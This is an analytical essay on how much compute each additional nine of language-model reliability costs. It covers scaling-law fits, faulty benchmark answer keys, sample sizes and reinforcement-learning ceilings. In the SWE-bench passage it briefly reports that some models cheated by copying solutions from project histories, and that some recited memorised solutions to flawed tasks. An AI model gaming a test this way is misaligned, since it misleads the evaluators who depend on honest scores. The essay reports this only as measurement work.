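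This curve seems to saturate on a chart of percentages because the second of those steps uses 102 times as much compute and adds less than one percentage point. But the model is still gaining nines at nearly the same rate per order of magnitude of compute. A flat top on a benchmark chart is therefore poor evidence of an error floor unless someone plots the failures on a logarithmic scale.

Error has a true floor when the accuracy curve levels off below 100%. If the curve's upper limit is 97%, the error rate never falls below 3% and the model never exceeds one and a half nines. Many fits estimate this limit from the data, which is sensible only if some of the models have come near it.

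### Tasks that do not follow the curve

All of these formulas assume that models with lower loss do steadily better on a task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Performance improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly improved.

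The text used to measure loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lay on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training set looked better. A link function is therefore specific to its training data, loss measure and task, and a developer can't reuse one from somebody else's models without checking it.

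Small differences in set-up can also affect whether accuracy follows loss. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fluctuated as loss fell in one team's results but improved steadily in the other's. One difference between the set-ups was the number of answer choices.

The figure of 39% may understate how often task error follows loss, because some of the irregular tasks are too small to measure well. Two of the 46 have only 32 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 points. Others were too hard for models of this size, which is why Gadre and colleagues had left many of them out of their main average. Lourie and colleagues also count tasks that start to improve late as irregular, even where a logistic curve would describe them. They note that one test looked trendless in one set of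 results only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Even so, the result undercuts any general claim that task error follows loss. Nobody knows beforehand on which tasks it will, and the tests that Krajewski and colleagues fitted well are among the field's most popular. Krajewski and colleagues also found that their models' accuracy on mathematics and code stayed at chance when they trained only on C4, which contains little of either, and that forecasts became dependable only above an amount of compute that varied by task.

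### Sudden jumps

In 2022 Wei and others described tasks on which small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly succeed, and called the larger models' abilities emergent. Schaeffer argued in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers.

Success on a task can rise sharply while accuracy on each token improves gradually. If a task requires an exact answer of 20 tokens and token errors are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 1% of the time. At 90% per token it is right 12% of the time, and at 99% it is right 82% of the time. A score that gives credit for each correct token would not show this jump.

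Du and others replied in 2024 that some breaks are real and that certain abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold. Lourie and colleagues cite work in which improvements stayed abrupt even under smoother scores. Each explanation can hold for different tasks. Which one holds affects forecasting, because a smoother score lets a developer see progress in small models, but small models give no information about performance past a real threshold.

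The dispute matters less for nines than it might appear, because the jump takes accuracy only from near 0% to perhaps 80%. After that, error on the whole answer falls with the same exponent as error per token. Accuracy on a task can therefore jump sharply on the way to the first nine, while reaching the second still requires millions of times as much compute.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The newest tests use Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin team built for this purpose. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, training budgets run from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and the team published its forecast for the largest model in advance. The forecast used 1/300 of the final run's compute and predicted the loss to within 0.2%.

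Task accuracy was harder to predict than loss. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, too narrow a range to fit a link function from loss to accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delphi team instead fitted this function on other developers' models.

Van Adrichem and colleagues instead made the problems easier by degrees, so that weak models could solve some of them. In one method they showed the model the first part of a worked solution, and in another the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each token. Accuracy rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as the amount of help increased, and giving more help had much the same effect as using a larger model. The team could therefore fit accuracy as a single function of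 compute and help, then use it to estimate the accuracy of a large model with no help.

The third method, fitted only to models of up to 10^20 FLOP, predicted the accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of its true value, 25.9%. An ordinary logistic fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Across five model families and three sets of problems, the median forecast error was 21 points with the ordinary fit and 4.3 with the third method. In one case the ordinary fit predicted almost 100% accuracy on competition mathematics for a model that scored 12%.

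The method needs worked solutions, and its third version also needs a suitable stronger model. The results also depended on training several copies of each small model from different random starting values. With only one copy per budget, the method's predictions for Delphi missed by an average of 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Delphi was the only one of the five model families trained as a series on a single recipe, and the other four consist of finished commercial-style models that may differ in more than size.

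A thousandfold extrapolation accurate to within 3 percentage points is a considerable advance on the older fits, but it concerns the lower end of the curve. The same margin would be useless at higher reliability, because a forecast of 97%, give or take 3 points, covers everything from 1.2 nines to perfection. A useful forecast for a system with three nines would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a point.

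### Nines that nobody has observed

The table gives the highest success rate in the data used for each fit and the behaviour the formula assumes at unlimited compute. The first entry comes from the fitted constants, and the third from the ratio of absolute to relative errors.

| Study | Highest success rate reached | Error at unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tests | about 54% | 19% to 26%, from the fit |
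| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K, one attempt | below about 14%, by the fit | 86% or 98%, depending on the formula |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | about 93% on one, 81% or less on the rest | zero, by assumption |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi on GSM8K | 25.9% | set by a fitted upper limit |

Only one benchmark score in the table exceeds 90%, and none comes near 99%. Anything these formulas imply about 99% or 99.9% is therefore extrapolation.

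The Delphi results do not settle which curve accuracy follows. Suppose the 10^21 FLOP model solved 2% of GSM8K, the top of the reported range, and take the measured 25.9% at 10^23 FLOP. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.62 fits both points, and so does the formula of Krajewski and colleagues with an exponent of 0.23. Both curves approach perfect accuracy as compute grows. At 10^22 FLOP, halfway between the points on a log scale, the logistic curve gives 7.8% and the formula gives 10.0%, a difference smaller than the error of the best forecast. The curves differ much more in the compute multiples they imply at higher accuracy.

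| Step | Logistic curve | Power law in −ln Q |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% to 90% | 190 | 63,000 |
| 90% to 99% | 49 | 26,000 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 42 | 22,000 |

On the logistic curve, a model with about GPT-4's training compute would reach the first nine, and two more nines would take 2,000 times as much compute. On the other curve, the first nine alone would take about 6×10^27 FLOP, or 300 times GPT-4's compute, and the second would be out of reach. A third curve could pass through the same points and level off at 95%. Choosing among the three curves requires models from a single family that already succeed more than 90% of the time, and enough test questions to count their remaining failures.

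## Error floors and the difficulty of measuring many nines

Some fitted accuracy curves level off below 100%, which would limit how many nines additional compute can add. Often the curve levels off because the test marks some correct answers as wrong. Even with correct marking, few tests have enough questions to measure reliability much beyond the first nine.

### What a floor adds to the cost of a nine

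With a floor F, only the excess error, E − F, follows the power law. Going from an error rate of E₁ to E₂ therefore takes

C₂/C₁ = ((E₁ − F)/(E₂ − F))^(1/α)

With an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, going from 10% to 1% error takes about 2,150 times the compute. With a floor of 0.5%, the error above the floor has to fall from 9.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 19 instead of 10, which raises the compute multiple to about 18,000. An error of 0.1% is below this floor, so no amount of compute can reach it.

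| Floor | Compute multiple, 10% to 1% error | Compute multiple, 1% to 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 0.01% | 2,220 | 2,960 |
| 0.05% | 2,510 | 18,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,960 | unreachable |
| 0.5% | 18,300 | unreachable |
| 0.9% | 3.4 million | unreachable |

An error floor has little effect until the target error comes close to it. With a floor of 0.05% and a scaling exponent of 0.3, the second nine takes only 17% more compute than it would without a floor, so a developer who has just reached 99% has had almost no warning that the third nine will take 8.5 times the compute multiple expected without one. The effect is larger at lower exponents. A floor at half the target error, as in this example, raises the multiple about 70-fold at an exponent of 0.15 and about 600-fold at 0.1.

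Faulty test questions can put a floor under the scores of a model that has none. If a share q of the questions have wrong answer keys and the model fails all of them, then

measured error = q + (1 − q)·E

Suppose q is 5% and a new model cuts the true error from 1% to 0.1%, a gain of one nine. The measured error falls only from 5.95% to 5.10%, which is less than a tenth of a nine.

### Wrong keys, missing information and open questions

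Wrong answer keys are the simplest cause of a floor. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key lists 2, so a model loses the point for correctly answering 14.

Missing information causes failures in real use too. If someone tells an office assistant to email Alex, and two colleagues have that name, even an assistant that interprets the request perfectly will sometimes pick the wrong one because it lacks information about which one the person meant.

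Other questions have no single right answer. Two good editors may disagree about which opening suits a story, and no extra detail in the prompt would make one of them wrong. An "error rate" on these questions measures how often the model disagrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

More training compute does not remove any of these floors. Removing them requires correcting wrong answer keys, adding detail to vague requests, and defining success differently for open questions.

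### A ceiling measured in information

A theorem by Majumdar covers both missing information and open questions. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the office has 1,024 employees, each equally likely to be the intended recipient, identifying the recipient takes 10 bits. The name Alex narrows the choice to two people, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the request has supplied 9 bits.

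Majumdar calls this share the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer Y before anyone reads the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ceiling here is 90%. The theorem states that no model's output can carry more information about the right answer than the prompt does. A model computes its output from the prompt and some random numbers, which are unrelated to which Alex the user meant. Computation can't create information about the answer, so the result holds for a model of any size or design.

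The ceiling is a share of information, so it can be higher or lower than the best possible success rate. The assistant with a 90% ceiling can pick the right Alex at most half the time. Conversely, if the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 99% of the time and the prompt offers no clue, the ceiling is zero, but a model that always answers "yes" has two nines of reliability.

Finding the floor on the error rate requires knowing how often the most likely answer to each prompt is the right one. Suppose that one request in 100 has two equally likely answers and the rest are clear. The best possible assistant then fails on half of the unclear requests, so the floor is 0.5%. With a scaling exponent of 0.3, going from 90% to 99% reliability then requires 18,000 times the compute, and 99.9% is impossible.

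Majumdar also derives a lower bound on the failure rate, but it is informative only for tasks with very unpredictable outputs. If the assistant answers the Alex request with one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about −32%, which is useless because a failure rate can't be negative. Majumdar notes that the bound is trivial for tasks whose outputs are nearly determined, which are the ones where developers want many nines.

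The split of the remaining gap is more useful in practice:

1 − R* = resolvable gap + subjective gap

The resolvable gap is the share of uncertainty that existing information, such as the user's address book, would remove. The subjective gap is what would remain even with all of that information. Majumdar proves that extra context, whether from retrieval, worked examples or a tool, can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. A formal proof has neither gap, an ambiguous coding request has only the resolvable one, and creative writing has a subjective gap.

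A model can also close part of the resolvable gap by asking clarifying questions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 flagship model, Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Tests that allow only a single reply can't measure this benefit, so the error floor from vague prompts may be higher in a benchmark than in use.

As evidence that ceilings differ, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the top five models score almost the same. The best scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but mostly well below the maximum in writing. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because models may score alike when developers train them in similar ways, and writing scores depend on how strictly the judge grades. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

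Some impossibility proofs sound stronger but reveal even less about nines. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that any computable model gives infinitely many wrong answers to questions about whether a given program will ever stop. If there were only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections to the model and solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. But the proof doesn't establish how often people ask those questions, so a model could fail on infinitely many inputs and still have six nines on the requests it receives.

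### Plateaus that belong to the test

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, assuming that mistakes in the answer key cause most of the remaining failures. Vendrow and colleagues checked that assumption on fifteen such benchmarks, using samples of 109 to 600 questions. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. Then they corrected the wrong answers in the key and removed the badly written questions, so that a perfect score was possible. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks.

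Researchers removed 26 questions from a sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected one. These changes affected 9% of the sample, though the introduction to their paper gives 5%. The average number of failures per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks that allowed this comparison, faulty questions accounted for more than half.

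On some other benchmarks, however, most failures were real model errors. Faults in the test explained only 5% of failures on high-school mathematics questions and 10% on the Winograd set, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

The GSM8K figures also show that the share of flawed questions is closer to an upper limit on the floor than an estimate of it. Cleaning affected 27 questions but removed only about five failures per model. On the other 22 or so, the models typically gave the answer in the flawed key, perhaps because they guessed what the writer had meant or had seen the question in training.

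Even when scored against clean answer keys, every January 2025 model tested got some simple questions wrong. OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, the best overall, missed 2 of 274 GSM8K questions and 5 of 195 Winograd questions. It averaged 0.75% error, or 2.1 nines, across five categories of text task. Mistral Small, the weakest model, averaged 11%.

Many of these failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. In problems about buses, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided correctly but then rounded up a result that was already a whole number. It did so in 20% of cases where the right answer was prime. Newer models may no longer make these mistakes, but a random sample of questions can easily miss a fault that appears in only one kind of question.

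Hard tests are more difficult to clear of errors because few people can check the answers. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, consists of problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) estimated the share of problems that existing models could solve with unlimited attempts. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, a cautious figure given that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

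By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, together 42% of the set. Errors in the benchmark must have accounted for some of the apparent limit on model performance.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised every model's score but left the rankings mostly unchanged. A faulty test can therefore be good enough to compare models but give a badly wrong estimate of how many nines each one has.

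Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public software projects, in which a model has to fix a reported problem and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

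Most of the flaws arose where strict tests required something the task description left out. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three separate faults, but the description covers only one.

If a model failed all 82 flawed tasks and passed everything else, it would score 83.6%, which is short of the first nine. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and flaws in the test probably explain much of that slowdown. A model can score above 83.6% if it remembers solutions to the flawed tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it examined could recite details of some tasks or their solutions.

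OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

Yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, ten points above what a model could get from sound tasks alone. Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix, a fault the engineers listed in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped the test after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects'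 histories.

Errors in a test can cause correct answers to be marked wrong or wrong answers to be marked correct. Checking only the answers marked wrong takes less work than checking them all, but it finds only the first kind of error.

### How many trials each nine takes

Even a flawless test has to be large enough. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

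(1 − p)^n

To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a developer needs n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. That gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Each additional nine takes ten times as many trials. Any failure along the way raises the number.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
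| 90% success | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a system must be well above the target reliability to be likely to pass. A system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, a system needs an error rate of about 0.035%, which is nearly three and a half nines. A developer can reduce the required margin by running a longer test that allows some failures.

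The share of flawed questions must also be much smaller than the error rate being claimed. A test of 3,000 questions with flaws at GSM8K's rate would contain about 270 flawed ones, but a claim of 99.9% reliability that depends on seeing no failures requires every answer to be marked correctly.

A high score can prove little, as GPT-6 Astra's result on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows. OpenAI reports 97.6% on Tier 4, which has 43 problems. Epoch AI has published two of them and normally scores models on the other 41. Answering 40 of those 41 correctly would give 97.6%.

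One failure in 41 trials is not quite enough to establish the first nine, which takes 46 trials with one failure. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 87% to 99.9%, or from 0.9 to 3.2 nines. A model that fails one problem in 20 would do at least this well 39% of the time. Astra is clearly far ahead of Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.2% on the same tier in OpenAI's table, but the result gives almost no evidence about whether Astra has a second nine.

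Differences between scores are just as uncertain on so few problems. On the uncorrected Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

Telling a floor from a slow power law takes thousands of test questions. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate, its successor gets ten times the compute, and the power law's exponent is 0.3. Without a floor, the error rate should fall to 0.50%. With a floor of 0.5%, it should fall only to 0.75%. A developer needs about 5,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

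Measuring a model's reliability on new requests requires more distinct questions, not just more runs of the same ones. A hundred runs of 41 problems give 4,100 results, which can precisely measure how reliable a model is on those 41. But if the model always fails the same kind of problem, as some models did with the order of two events, the extra runs give no information about kinds of problem that the test leaves out. The effective number of trials for estimating reliability on new requests is then closer to 41 than to 4,100.

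## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most scaling curves for language models come from pretraining on next-token prediction. Since 2024, developers have also spent large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, which trains the pretrained model further by rewarding correct answers, and on letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers. Accuracy rises steadily with both, but the best-known measurements cover the middle of the accuracy range and give little information about later nines.

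Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code with tests. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the checker scores each one. Training then makes the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely. If every solution is right, the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 99% of the time gets all of them right on 85% of problems, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time does so on 98%. The share of useful problems therefore falls almost tenfold with each additional nine, as it does with randomly chosen training examples.

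Once a model can use longer reasoning, it needs no further training to do so. It writes intermediate steps as ordinary tokens, tries another approach if one fails, and then gives its answer. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but the reasoning adds to the cost of every request.

### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two charts that many later announcements have imitated. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, against the logarithm of compute, with one varying the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other the compute used for thinking. In both, the points lie close to a straight line.

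OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy = a + s·log10(C)

For thinking, the slope s is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, C. Starting from 80%, the line reaches 100% at 4.6 times the compute and 110% at ten times, so it has to bend. If it stayed straight until just before 100%, later nines would take absurdly little extra compute, with only 7% more needed to go from 99% to 99.9%. Ord takes the line to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

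The middle of a curve doesn't determine how it bends near the top. The table compares five curves that all rise from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute.

| Curve | Compute multiple, 90% to 99% | Compute multiple, 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.07 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 17 | 8 |
| Logistic curve | 54 | 46 |
| Power law in −ln(accuracy) | 240 | 220 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 85% | unreachable | unreachable |

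Halfway between the two shared points on the logarithmic axis, the five curves give accuracies of 50% to 59%. An AIME exam has 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, so an ordinary set of results would not be enough to tell the curves apart reliably. But depending on the curve, the second nine takes twice the compute, takes 240 times the compute, or can't be reached.

### A fitted curve with a ceiling

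Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that includes the bend. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of these and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every test. They described the average pass rate R by

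R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. C includes only the compute for reinforcement learning.

Subtracting R from A gives the remaining shortfall:

A − R = (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

When C is much larger than C_mid, the denominator is close to 1. The error rate E = 1 − R is then

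E ≈ (1 − A) + (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B

This is a power law with a floor. The floor is 1 − A, and the excess error falls with exponent B.

| Run | Ceiling A | Nines at the ceiling | Exponent B | Compute multiple to cut excess error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 0.41 | 1.92 | 3.3 |
| Eight attempts per problem instead of 16 | 0.585 | 0.38 | 2.44 | 2.6 |
| Longer reasoning allowed | 0.645 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 3.4 |
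| Larger batches | 0.645 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 3.9 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 4.0 |

These exponents are about ten times those for excess loss in pretraining, so a run nears its ceiling quickly. The longest run used larger batches and lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half predicted the second half closely. By the fitted constants, it ended within 1.5 percentage points of its ceiling, so even with unlimited further training on the same recipe, the model would still have failed over a third of the problems.

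The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one collection of problems, so it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. Several choices changed it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the compute. Raising the length limit on answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and larger batches had a similar effect. In an early version of the recipe, changing the formula for weighting each solution in an update also raised the ceiling considerably, as did using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which took it from 0.52 to 0.61.

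Other choices mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. They include how the update averages over solutions, how it rescales rewards, and whether training penalises long answers. Training was also much faster when the machines that generate solutions ran continuously instead of pausing for each update, and this had at most a small effect on the ceiling.

This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues took their final recipe and undid one choice at a time, every version had about the same ceiling, within the error margin of 0.02 they estimated from three identical runs. Even the weighting formula and the precise arithmetic then mattered mostly for speed. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore not raise the ceiling of a strong one.

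The recipe permanently drops a problem from training once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. This raised the average pass rate, because the compute went to problems the model failed more often. But it also means that training on each problem stops at the first nine of reliability, so a developer who wanted 99.9% would need some other way to find and correct the rare failures.

### Whether there is a ceiling at all

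The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a plain power law with a ceiling to their longest run. Fitted to the data from 1,500 GPU-hours to the halfway point at 50,000, it had a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy, which implies unlimited nines. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. Their S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the completed run flattened at about that level.

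In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a pure power law in compute, which has no ceiling on accuracy, to the error rate on 500 held-out mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent grew with model size, but the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The power law explained over 99% of the variation for both the Qwen and Llama 3 models. However, the largest Qwen model solved only about 59% of the problems and the largest Llama model about 50%. These results cover less than half a nine of reliability, so the close fit can't rule out a ceiling at higher accuracy.

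*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between a straight line in log compute and the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues. They trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 200 steps, fitted both curves, then continued training to step 350. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

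Cheng and colleagues also give a reason why both formulas fit so well. In a simplified model of training, where reinforcement learning only shifts the balance between good and bad solution strategies, either formula matches the true curve to within 1% over a range of up to 30 percentage points. Both formulas should therefore fit closely over such a range, regardless of which one fails later.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning mostly buys longer reasoning

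Reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning somewhat more accurate at a given length, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord argues that the second effect accounts for most of the gain. In his example of an early reasoning model, the reasoning became about 30 times longer, and this added far more accuracy than the training did at a fixed length.

Ord then compares the two kinds of compute using OpenAI's charts, where the slope for reinforcement learning is half the slope for thinking. The same gain therefore takes twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute for thinking, or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 model shows a roughly similar trend, with accuracy on another version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold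 increase in compute. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. This fits the halved slope, which implies a ratio of the square root of ten, or roughly three.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because it used so little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart published by xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concludes that much of the further progress from compute will have to come from longer reasoning, which requires additional compute every time the model is used.

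For late nines, Ord's comparison holds only if both curves bend in the same way. If the curve for reinforcement learning is the curve for thinking stretched over twice as many orders of magnitude, then an improvement that takes a given multiple of thinking compute takes the square of that multiple in reinforcement learning compute. On the logistic curve in the first table, going from 90% to 99% would take 54 times the thinking or about 2,900 times the reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning reaches a ceiling first, there is no such conversion. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with longer answers, which fits Ord's view that much of the benefit comes through length.

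Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, and that for tasks a model can already solve, more thinking often seems the more efficient use of compute. It disputes Ord's figure of 10,000, which rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100, but those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, and a steeper slope in the middle of the curve doesn't imply a higher limit on performance.

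Epoch AI also argues that the cost of longer reasoning is temporary, because the price of reaching a fixed level of accuracy falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025), which partly uses Epoch AI's data, also found that prices for fixed benchmark scores were falling rapidly. Part of the saving comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warns that such models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a given number of nines in real use may be falling more slowly.

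Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models now use more compute per task partly because they complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. A separate Redwood Research essay estimates that a leading model costs about 3% as much as human labour on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and that this share has not risen. This weakens the claim that thinking is becoming unaffordable. But the estimate is for tasks the model fails half the time, so it doesn't show what reliable work costs.

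In a February 2026 exchange, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord also argued that reinforcement learning improves only skills that developers can check and care enough to train, so benchmarks now overstate progress on everything else. Experiments give this some support. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved results in code and science, and made their larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found gains on some untrained tasks and losses on others, and whether a task improved often depended on the model. Training that adds nines of reliability in mathematics may therefore not add any in other areas.

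### When longer reasoning adds errors

Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies have found that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models from several developers typically wrote more tokens on medical questions they got wrong.

Accuracy drops more on long answers for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best group but only 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest group, a few points below its peak.

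Hard problems take longer and are easier to get wrong, so these figures don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Suppose four chains of reasoning are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated the two effects. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain of reasoning, forced the copy to answer at once, and let the original continue. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued improved by 20.0 points, but the chains that finished were mostly correct, and losing them lowered the average by 24.4 points. Continuing improved the answers on average in all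 eleven set-ups, although the gain was not statistically significant in the run with the longest token limit.

Continued reasoning can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, and restarted the reasoning four times from each. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, so the losses all came from the other 31. Always stopping at the right time would have raised the model's overall accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1%.

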